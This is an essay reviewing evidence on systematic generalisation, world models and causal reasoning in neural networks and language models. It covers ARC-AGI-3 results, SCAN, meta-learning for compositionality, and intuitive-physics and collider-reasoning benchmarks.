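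The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. Sometimes a model noticed what an action did but failed to combine such observations into a correct general rule. Sometimes it treated the game as one it already knew. In other cases it completed an early level without learning anything that helped with the next. Lake and colleagues would have expected similar failures from a learner without a good model of the game.

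Part of the problem, however, was the software that connects a model to the game. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it as it grew. The standard set-up passes on only the notes that a model keeps.

The scores then rose very quickly, beginning with GPT-6 Astra's in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports those scores and notes that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably when the set-up preserved its reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of 4 December, when the foundation released its annual results.

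| System | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (March 2026) | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The right-hand column seems the fairer comparison with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. By that standard, the best systems of late 2026 learn these unfamiliar games from as little experience as people do. ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

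A model can learn a game from little experience and still take hours to do it. In a series of experiments in the summer of 2026 with somewhat older models, half of the playthroughs of a single game took more than four hours, because the models reasoned and wrote programs at length between moves. People learn new games in few actions and also within minutes.

### Agents that write their own models

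Several successful agents write an explicit model of the game as they play. Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes the rules as a Python program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan before acting. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, works similarly. It first decides which parts of the grid to treat as objects, then writes a program for how they change. It scored about 99% on the public games. This approach resembles EMPA's, except that the language model chooses the terms of the description, which EMPA's designers had to supply.

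*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of this year's competition. The agent's weights do not change in response to the test games. As in meta-learning, slow training produces a system that learns quickly by other means, here by reading its own notes. NVIDIA (2026) reported that a system built around Claude Opus 5 raised its score from 30% to 100%.

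None of these results shows that the explicit model is responsible, since the systems differ in many other ways. Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It compared four versions of one agent on the 25 public games. The first had to keep a description of the game in ordinary text. The second also had to maintain a working program of the rules. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth was also told to check that the program reproduced every recorded screen exactly. Each version played every game once with each of two models, at two levels of reasoning effort.

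| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Checking helped every time, though sometimes only slightly. With GPT-5.5 at the higher effort, the checked version used more than three times as much computing as the text version, by Rodionov's measure. The program alone made little difference or worsened results in three of the four rows. A better model or more effort often mattered more than the choice of version. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text version finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The games were already public when OpenAI released that model, so it may have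 benefited from earlier exposure.

A capable agent, then, does not need to maintain its model as a program. But Rodionov did not test an agent that kept no explicit model at all. Even the text version had to write down its current understanding of the game, and it could run short scripts at any time. GPT-6 Astra's habit of writing symbolic notes also does not prove that it needs them to succeed.

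This outcome is better for Lake and colleagues' argument than the Atari results were. BBF learned quickly without planning from a model, whereas the systems that learn unfamiliar games with human efficiency form hypotheses about objects and rules, test them, and plan, which is much of what Lake and colleagues recommended. But these systems learned to build such models in training, mostly from human text and code, and no engineer had to give them a theory of games. That is closer to what Botvinick and colleagues had hoped for.

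The alternative goals for Frostbite remain largely untested. Tsividis and colleagues suggested that EMPA could easily take on goals such as losing as fast as possible, but did not test this. An agent that has written a program of a game's rules should also be able to pursue such goals if the goal in its planner is changed. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit only for completing levels in few actions, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a system could lose on purpose or beat a friend by a single point.

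## Combining known words and rules in new ways

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known words and rules correctly. For example, losing a familiar game on purpose requires a player to combine rules it already knows with a goal it has never practised. Understanding language requires a similar ability, because most sentences are new combinations of old words. Lake and colleagues thought systematic generalisation required compositional models, and critics of neural networks have argued since 1988 that there is no reason to expect a generic network to be capable of it.

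### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn began their argument by observing that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

1. Human thought and language are systematic. The ability to understand some sentences goes together with the ability to understand certain others.
2. A symbolic system has this property by default. It represents the sentence as loves(John, Mary), and the same parts and the same rule also give loves(Mary, John).
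3. A neural network does not have it by default. Its pattern of activity for the whole sentence need not contain separate patterns for John, Mary and loving, so it might represent one sentence and be unable to represent the other.
4. Networks therefore do not explain why people are systematic, unless they implement a symbolic system.

They made a parallel argument about productivity, the ability to understand and produce an unlimited number of sentences, including ever longer ones.

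Fodor and Pylyshyn said they had no objection to networks as an account of how the brain carries out symbolic operations, so their conclusion is weaker than the claim that networks cannot combine known words and rules in new ways. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the argument is about explanation. They imagine minds whose language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list would store these well, but if every such mind has all four sentences and none has just three, the list does not explain why.

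Griffiths and colleagues describe two common replies. One is that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. The other is that specialised networks can be more so. Paul Smolensky, for example, proposed in the late 1980s that a network could multiply a pattern for each word by a pattern for its role:

sentence = John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ beloved,

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one pattern by every number in the other. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover role (1, 0) and the beloved role (0, 1). "John loves Mary" then becomes (1, 2, 3, 1), with John's numbers in the first two places and Mary's in the last two, and "Mary loves John" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). A network of this kind can represent both sentences if it can represent either, but only because its designer gave it roles. Smolensky accepted that systematicity comes almost free in a symbolic system and takes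 ingenuity in a network.

Symbolic systems can have gaps too. In his lecture slides on the argument, Andreas (2020) gives the example of a grammar with one class of nouns for subjects and another for objects, which could allow a sentence but forbid its reverse. English has such gaps, since "the cat sat on itself" is a sentence but "itself sat on the cat" is not. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a symbolic system has gaps only if it includes extra rules that create them, whereas a network needs something extra to avoid them.

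### SCAN

For three decades the argument rested mostly on thought experiments and small networks. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested it on the recurrent networks that then led the field in machine translation. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a series of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, four times over. A learner that has found the rule

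translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

can apply it to any verb. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the networks, which differed in type and size, and tested them on commands that were not in the training data. The accompanying table gives the best result for each test.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
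| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

A network trained on only 4% of the commands, chosen at random, got about 93% of the rest right. Even a small random sample contains most of the phrases that make up the test commands. By contrast, the training data for the "jump" test included phrases such as "run twice", but none that combined "jump" with another word. "Turn left" was easier because the left-turn action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks learned how it fits into longer sequences.

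Other details also suggest that the networks had not learned rules. A network that had mastered "turn left" translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". When Lake and Baroni added combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy rose gradually, to 38% with eight commands and 88% with 32. Someone who understood that jumping is an action like walking would need one example at most. The network's internal representations explain part of the failure. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" scored only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as similar to the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over.

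The same thing happened in a small translation experiment. A network learned from many repetitions that "I am daxy" is "je suis daxiste" in French, but then correctly translated only one of eight simple variants such as "you are daxy". It correctly translated all eight variants with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

How much SCAN proves is debatable. Lake and Baroni conceded that "jump" on its own gives a network little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. In response, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. But *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new combinations of words that networks had already seen in other combinations, such as "jump around right", and recurrent networks still did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks did better, according to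 *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), though their errors were unsystematic. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) improved substantially on other recurrent networks by changing the architecture to handle a word's grammatical role separately from its meaning. This is the kind of answer Smolensky gave, and it leaves open whether a generic network could do the same.

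### How people combine invented words

Nobody had shown that people would pass a test like SCAN without the help of English. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, therefore taught people a language of seven invented words, whose meanings were sequences of coloured circles. Four words named a colour each. If "dax" is red, "wif" green and "lug" blue, the other three words worked like this:

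- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one works out the colours on each side of "kiki" and swaps the two sides, which gives blue, green, red, green. The fourth colour word, "zup", was the counterpart of "jump". It appeared only by itself in the 14 study examples, but every test instruction included it. The examples stayed on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory.

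Thirty people took part, and 25 passed the attention checks. They answered 84% of instructions with a single function correctly and 76% of those that combined functions. When an instruction was longer than any example they had studied, they answered correctly 72.5% of the time. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never scored above 2.5% on the test. The people had an advantage because they already knew at least one language, while the networks had no prior training, but the results do establish that people can combine known words and rules in new ways, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said.

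People also made characteristic mistakes. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated word by word, as if every word named one colour. When they got "kiki" wrong, they often kept the original order instead of reversing it. To see whether these were general assumptions, the researchers asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Seventeen gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in word order. In another experiment, 20 of 22 people who had learned that "dax" means red gave "zup" a different meaning. Children make the same assumption, called mutual exclusivity, when they learn words. These inductive biases mislead people about words like "kiki", but they also let people rule out most other possible languages before seeing any evidence.

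### Meta-learning for compositionality

A standard network learns a single set of word meanings, so it can succeed by memorising how each word behaves. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, removed this option by changing the language in every training episode. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. It applies meta-learning to the problem of combining words, and works as follows:

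1. Generate a small language at random. Four of its words name colours, and three are functions with randomly assembled rules. "Fep" may repeat a colour in one episode and name a colour in the next.
2. Use the language to produce 14 study examples and 10 new instructions.
3. Give the network all the study examples and one instruction as a single input.
4. Adjust the weights to make the right answer more probable. Do the same for the study examples themselves, which the network only has to copy.
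5. Move on to another language, and repeat for 100,000 languages.

Word meanings change from episode to episode, so the network can answer only by using the examples it is given. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019) had used a simpler version, in which each episode gave the meanings of three out of four words and the network had to infer the fourth by elimination. The 2023 network was a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with about 1.4 million weights and no built-in grammar.

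Lake and Baroni then fixed the weights and gave the network the language from the human experiment, which they had kept out of its training.

| | People | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any study example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Word-by-word translations, as a share of errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Failures to reverse, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

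These percentages are for answers sampled at random according to the network's probabilities. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best training run got everything right. Its human-like errors are less impressive than its accuracy, because Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed such errors into the training answers. A symbolic model with the same biases built in predicted people's answers on this test about as well as the network did, but the network better predicted their free guesses about words they had never seen.

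MLC also reduced errors on SCAN's "jump" commands, from 99.3% for an ordinary transformer to 0.2% for the same architecture with MLC. The training episodes swapped the meanings of existing words, and the procedure used a little knowledge of which words are of the same type. On COGS, where the task is to convert English sentences into logical form, MLC reduced the error rate for new words and word combinations from 6.1% to 0.9%. But the network failed completely on SCAN's long action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the instructions are new, but does not extend to forms of generalisation not covered in training.

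Two later studies extended the method beyond invented words and SCAN. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) gave networks similar practice on about as much real English as a child might hear, and they classified new words correctly 72% to 77% of the time in a test with four options. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to shapes on a grid. For example, an object's shape might signal that it should rotate, its colour that it should move right, and a neighbouring object that it should extend to the left. The network saw examples of single changes and of pairs, and had to apply all three together. It was right 87% of the time on average over four divisions of the data, but only 21% when the examples did not include pairs.

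### Where the meta-trained network fails

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Woydt and Wüst (2025) replied in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that networks like theirs succeed, if at all, only in a very narrow set-up. Two papers from 2026 documented the failures in detail.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the published network on other instructions in the language of the human experiment. It could interpret "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but when they replaced the first "zup" with another colour word, it gave the intended answer for only 46% of the possible pairings of words and colours, or 64% when the study examples were shuffled. This is much like understanding "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Of 100 randomly generated instructions, the network always got 51 right and always got 25 wrong. With the study examples in a fixed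 order, its accuracy on the altered instruction was 62% if "zup" meant green and 16% if it meant yellow.

They also changed the number of repetitions. In training, functions had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn a word that repeats a colour nine times or one that leaves it unchanged. It also could not copy the study examples of such words in its input. A new network trained on every length from two to eight except four could not reliably handle four, so the problem also occurs within the range.

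Lake and Baroni had said that unpractised forms would cause difficulty, so failures within the practised range are a more serious objection. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained a new copy of the network, which scored 95% on the standard test. They found that 178 of the 200 test languages used a set of rule forms that had also occurred together in training, so the test mostly requires the network to attach new words to familiar structures. As instructions grew from two words to eight, the longest length in training, accuracy fell from 98% to 65%.

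Willkomm and colleagues' most telling experiment used two rules, one that reverses the order of its arguments and one that keeps it. The study examples showed both rules and both ways of combining them. The researchers then asked the network for a chain of three steps: reverse, keep, reverse. When they asked about the inner and outer parts separately, the network answered both correctly in 98.8% of cases, but it never answered the whole chain correctly. Most of its answers matched the result of three reversals, a chain it handled without trouble.

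Both papers acknowledge that nobody has given people these tests. People also make many mistakes on long instructions, but a lapse in attention would not take someone from almost perfect on the parts to zero on the whole. Unless people are surprisingly bad at the three-step chain, the network's accuracy on the original test overstates how much it resembles them.

### Language models on compositional tests

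Language models receive no special training on invented grammars, though ordinary text may give them similar practice. Lake and Baroni reported that GPT-4 got 58% of their invented-word task right, far better than the recurrent networks of 2017 but well below people. On Compositional-ARC, the general-purpose models did much worse. GPT-4o solved 1.0% of the puzzles, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.7% and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.5%, against 78% for the small MLC network. The MLC network had an advantage because it had practised on more than 80,000 puzzles of this type. An 8-billion-parameter language model that had already trained on similar grids improved from 0.7% to 78% after training briefly on each puzzle's own examples.

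All of these models are out of date. No one appears to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on SCAN, the invented-word task or Compositional-ARC, so the low scores cannot be assumed to apply to them. The best indirect evidence is that current systems learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people do. Learning these games involves working out what each action does and then combining actions in ways the game has not shown. A current system is therefore unlikely to still score near zero on puzzles with three simple changes, though this is an inference rather than a measurement.

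Griffiths and colleagues note that language models can combine things that have rarely or never occurred together, such as by writing a proof in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many primes. They also note that a misspelling or a change of capital letters can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and conclude that the gap between networks and people is "smaller than ever before" but still exists.

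### Depth, reasoning and tools

The most persistent weakness is in handling many parts at once. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) built web tasks out of familiar components, such as forms and menus. As the number of components rose from three to eight, the success rate of GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 46%, and that of the open model Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 19%. Some decline is inevitable because each added component is another chance to fail. But if GPT-4o-mini's errors on each component were independent, a 97% success rate with three components would imply about 92% with eight (0.97^(8/3) ≈ 0.92). The actual decline was much steeper, so most of it came from combining the components. The paper's method raised the success rates at eight components to 88% for GPT-4o-mini and 61% for Qwen3-8B. Both models are small, and GPT-4o-mini is also old.

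Problems can be hard for reasons other than length. A SCAN command spells out what to do, while many real problems state only the desired result. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained transformers to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The largest solved 80% of randomly generated problems but only 54% of a set in which the moves partly cancelled or hid one another's effects, even though these took five to eight moves and its training had included up to nine. With nine to twelve moves, it solved 16%. When the researchers supplied all but the last move, as a SCAN command in effect does, performance returned to roughly the level of the random problems. These were small networks trained from scratch that answered without intermediate reasoning, so the result is better evidence of what SCAN leaves out than of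 what current language models can do.

Step-by-step reasoning helps when the steps match the structure of the problem. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had a version of GPT-3 break each SCAN command into shorter ones and solve them in order, reusing the earlier answers. With 14 worked examples it got at least 99% right, even on the long action sequences on which MLC had failed. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached only 16%. The researchers supplied the method of breaking commands down, and SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training. Still, the result shows that MLC's failure on long sequences does not extend to all language models. Reasoning helped o3-mini less, though Mondorf and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning effort. It solved 64% of Compositional-ARC's puzzles when the examples showed the full combination of changes, against 22% for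 GPT-4o, but did no better than GPT-4o when it had to work out the combination from simpler cases.

Tools can do much of the combining. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that language models remain unreliable at solving new problems by composing familiar ones, despite their superhuman results elsewhere. They studied harnesses, the software that controls what a model receives each time it is called. In the harness that worked best, the text stays outside the model. The model writes a program that splits the text into pieces, calls a fresh copy of a model on each piece, and combines the answers. For instance, to count the questions of a certain type in a very long list, each copy labels a few entries and the program adds up the labels.

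Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model only on short tasks, with and without such harnesses, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. With the best harness, performance on the long tasks stayed close to performance on the short ones. Without a harness, the model improved much less on the long tasks than on the short ones. They attribute this to each call receiving a short, familiar input even when the whole task is new. The network needs to generalise less because a program does the composing, although the model has learned to write that program.

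### Evidence about the mechanism

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about what goes on inside a system, which correct answers cannot settle. Transformers have an attention mechanism, which the networks of 1988 lacked. It lets information at one position in a text determine which other positions the network draws on, and Griffiths and colleagues compare this to looking up an address in a computer's memory. Attention makes it easier for the network to treat a word as a value that can fill different roles, but it is evidently not enough, since an ordinary transformer got nearly all of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong.

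Tenenbaum and McCoy's networks for alternating number sequences are a small example of learned compositional structure. Willkomm and colleagues report that in MLC-type networks, researchers have so far traced the circuits for individual tasks, such as applying a single function, but not for a whole grammar. They add that altering a circuit can change the output as expected without revealing the mechanism the network normally uses. Researchers don't yet know whether the largest language models combine meanings by a general procedure or by many overlapping special ones.

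### What survives of the 1988 argument

MLC's error rate of 0.2% on the "jump" commands refutes the claim that networks cannot behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument did not depend on that claim, since they allowed that a network might implement a symbolic system. Lake and colleagues' 2017 prediction that gradient descent was unlikely to produce real compositionality also looks too pessimistic, though the three-step chain shows why they might still deny that MLC's compositionality is real.

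The claim that networks need not be systematic still holds. The same transformer got almost everything wrong or almost everything right on SCAN depending on how it was trained, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. Suitable training produces it, and the evidence so far suggests that it extends about as far as the training does. Small networks are systematic on grammars of the kind they were trained on, while language models, trained on a large share of everything people have written, are systematic much more widely, with weak spots that are hard to predict.

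Whether this counts against networks as a theory of the mind depends on why people are systematic. If the human mind guarantees systematicity, a network that needs the right practice to become systematic is missing something. But Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to compose functions and seem to improve between infancy and preschool. Everyone grows up practising language, which could explain why nobody understands "John loves Mary" without also understanding "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas would still want to know why practice gives people a general ability but gives the MLC network one that works only in some cases. Willkomm and colleagues propose training on a much wider range of grammars to see whether the failures disappear or only move elsewhere.

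## Have trained networks acquired models of objects, causes and agents?

The MLC network matched people on a test of combining rules but failed on a chain of three steps, even though it could handle the parts. In 2016 Lake and colleagues had worried about the same kind of gap in networks that learn physics. Their example was PhysNet, a convolutional network that Adam Lerer, Sam Gross and Rob Fergus built at Facebook to judge from a picture whether a tower of cubes would fall. PhysNet did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better than people on computer-generated ones. But it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to learn this one judgement about stacks of two to four cubes. Without further training, people can also predict what would happen if someone glued two of the cubes together.

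### Why transfer is a better test than accuracy

Block towers can show why accuracy on familiar cases is not enough to establish that a network has learned mechanics. One learner might judge a tower by checking whether the centre of each block lies over the block beneath it. Another might use mechanics and check whether the combined centre of gravity of all the blocks above each joint lies over the block below. The two methods always agree on two-block towers, so testing a network on those towers could not show which method it uses. They disagree on a tower of three blocks, each shifted 0.4 of a block's width to the right of the one beneath. Every centre lies over the block beneath, so the first method predicts that the tower will stand. But the combined centre of gravity of the upper two blocks is 0.6 widths from the middle of the bottom block, beyond its edge at 0.5, so the tower falls.

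A test of transfer uses cases that differ from the training in ways that distinguish between the possible explanations, as the three-block tower does. PhysNet passed a modest test of this kind when a version trained on two and three cubes coped with four. Lake and colleagues' bouncing-ball test, which included new shapes and tilted boxes, was harder. Peter Battaglia and colleagues' network passed part of it, but its designers had built in the assumption that scenes consist of objects. Whether general training produces the same ability is a harder question.

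### Impossible events

The impossible events that psychologists show to infants can also test networks that predict video. V-JEPA, from Meta, learns from natural videos with parts blanked out. An encoder turns the video into an internal representation, and a predictor fills in the representation of the missing part. In a test, V-JEPA receives the start of a clip, and the researchers calculate

surprise = distance between the predicted and the actual representation

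for the frames that follow. "Surprise" here is only a name for prediction error. The clips come in pairs that differ in one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The network is correct if its error is larger for the impossible clip, so guessing gives 50%.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reported that V-JEPA, a network trained on natural videos, scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% on two other tests. The paper compared V-JEPA with untrained networks, because clips can differ in superficial ways that require no knowledge of physics. In one test, untrained networks scored 58% on whether an object had support, while trained ones scored 98%. Training clearly helped with hidden objects and continuous paths,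 but did not reliably help with collisions or with whether solid things pass through one another. A network that predicted pixels, and multimodal language models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, barely beat the untrained networks.

Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system does not need built-in core knowledge to acquire intuitive physics. This directly challenged 2022 work by Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind. Their network passed infant-style tests when it received scenes already divided into objects, but similar networks without this division did much worse.

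The challenge soon looked weaker. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced realistic scenes with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras. Each scene has four versions. In one example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, so the ball's movement alone doesn't show whether a version is possible. The table shows accuracy on the old test and on the part of the new one whose answers the researchers have not released.

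| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 92.4% |

Some of this collapse may come from limited memory, since the new clips hide objects for longer and V-JEPA processes only a short window of frames at a time. Training on more video does not seem to solve the problem. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, compared a model trained on over 1.7 million hours of video with three trained on a few hundred hours or less. The first scored 52% on IntPhys 2, and the other three scored between 50% and 54%.

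A correct answer may have little to do with the impossible event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible, and measured the error there as well as over the whole clip. They examined a V-JEPA model early in its training on videos from cameras worn by young children. By the usual whole-clip score, it got 66 of 150 pairs right, but the score at the violation was wrong for 19 of those. In another 24 pairs, only the local score was right. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, so the problem is more serious for some models than for others.

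Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, ran the cleanest test of transfer. In their test, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

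V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. Using a single error cut-off to label events impossible gave 81% accuracy over the opening and 27% over the platform. A researcher who tested only the opening would have concluded that the network understood support. The three researchers come from two schools rather than an established laboratory, but they have published their code, and the design's logic is easy to check. They also found some relevant information in V-JEPA 2's internal representations, which a simple classifier used to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 about 58% of the time.

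The same problem affects smaller world models that learn how actions change a scene. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports higher prediction error, or "surprise", when an object suddenly jumps elsewhere in simple simulated environments. Hristov and colleagues found that changing colours also raises the error of such models, even though the physics stays the same.

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest studies, presents problems that require both sight and sound, such as matching a sound to the physical event that made it. On the problems that could be solved without further examples, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a leading general-purpose system, averaged 65.3% and a specialised network from Meta 65.5%. People scored between 84% and 99%, depending on the type of problem. As of late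 2026, networks still lag well behind people at judging physical events from raw perception, although they have caught up in unfamiliar games made of coloured cells.

### Towers and orbits

Researchers can ask multimodal language models much more about a tower than PhysNet could answer, because these models can reply in words. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested five of them on the photographs that Lerer and colleagues had used. Most could name the background colour, but only OpenAI's GPT-4V judged stability reliably better than chance, and the difference was slight. People were right 66% of the time. In another task, the models had to say how many blocks would fall if someone removed one from a larger tower. GPT-4V came close to human accuracy, but its ratings of how much one block was responsible for holding up the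 others had little in common with people's. The other four models gave the same rating for every picture.

All of these models are now obsolete, but newer ones often answer from general knowledge instead of from the input they are given. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 3,300 problems that combined video with text and asked for physical quantities. The answers often sounded plausible but were numerically wrong, and depended more on memorised facts about the world than on the video. Someone who knows how fast cars usually travel can give a reasonable estimate of a car's speed without watching the video.

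The planetary network that predicted orbits well but forces badly lacked such general knowledge. Vafa and colleagues exposed this weakness with a method that can test any network for a suspected world model. They train the network a little further, using a few examples of a new quantity that depends only on the true state of the world. If the network already represents that state, it should generalize sensibly from the examples. If it groups situations in some other way, researchers can identify that grouping from its mistakes.

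Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained it to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with the same legal next moves as the real one. It had apparently kept what it needed to predict moves and lost other facts about the position. The network had built a kind of model, but one too narrow to answer many new questions. The result does not rule out that prediction can lead to a fuller model. Training a network to predict forces, masses and orbits together would favor a representation of what connects them.

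### Two causes and one effect

Language models have done better on causal reasoning, at least when someone describes the causes to them. A standard test uses a "collider", in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. Suppose that snow and signal faults each occur on 20% of days and can each make a train late. A common model of such cases is

P(late) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂,

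where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if there is snow or a fault and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b covers all other reasons for delay. With strengths of 0.8 and b = 0.1, snow alone makes the train late 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 82% of the time.

If we know only that the train is late, the probability of snow is 47%. Learning of a signal fault lowers it to 23%, because the fault already accounts for the delay. Learning that the signals are working raises it to 67%. This effect is called explaining away. Before we know whether the train is late, learning of a signal fault does not change the probability of snow.

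Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on 11 questions about colliders. The questions gave no exact probabilities, so no single number was correct, but a set of answers could still be more or less consistent. The students explained away too little. Whether one cause was present changed their estimate for the other by only about 10 percentage points, compared with 44 in the train example. They also tended to treat the two causes as related when they should have been independent. Most of the models explained away strongly and treated the causes as independent.

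The models' answers also fitted the formula well when random strings of letters replaced the names of the causes, so the models were not simply recalling facts about the economy or the weather. Irrelevant text made many of them less consistent, but step-by-step reasoning largely corrected this. Most models followed the stated causal model more strictly than people did, which made them less human-like than Lake and colleagues might have wanted. People seemed to allow for unstated causes, which is often sensible in everyday life.

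### Shortcuts in causal benchmarks

Other evidence of causal reasoning in language models comes from benchmarks with computer-generated questions. Each question in CLADDER, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, describes a set of causal relationships, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes-or-no answer. The program can generate new questions indefinitely, which was supposed to rule out memorisation. Current reasoning models regularly answer more than 90% of the questions correctly.

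Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the generator leaves patterns in its questions. Many questions ask whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely, and give the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment. Comparing the two numbers almost always gives the right answer, even when the question also describes a hidden common cause that ought to matter. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no knowledge of causality, scored 87% using surface features of the text.

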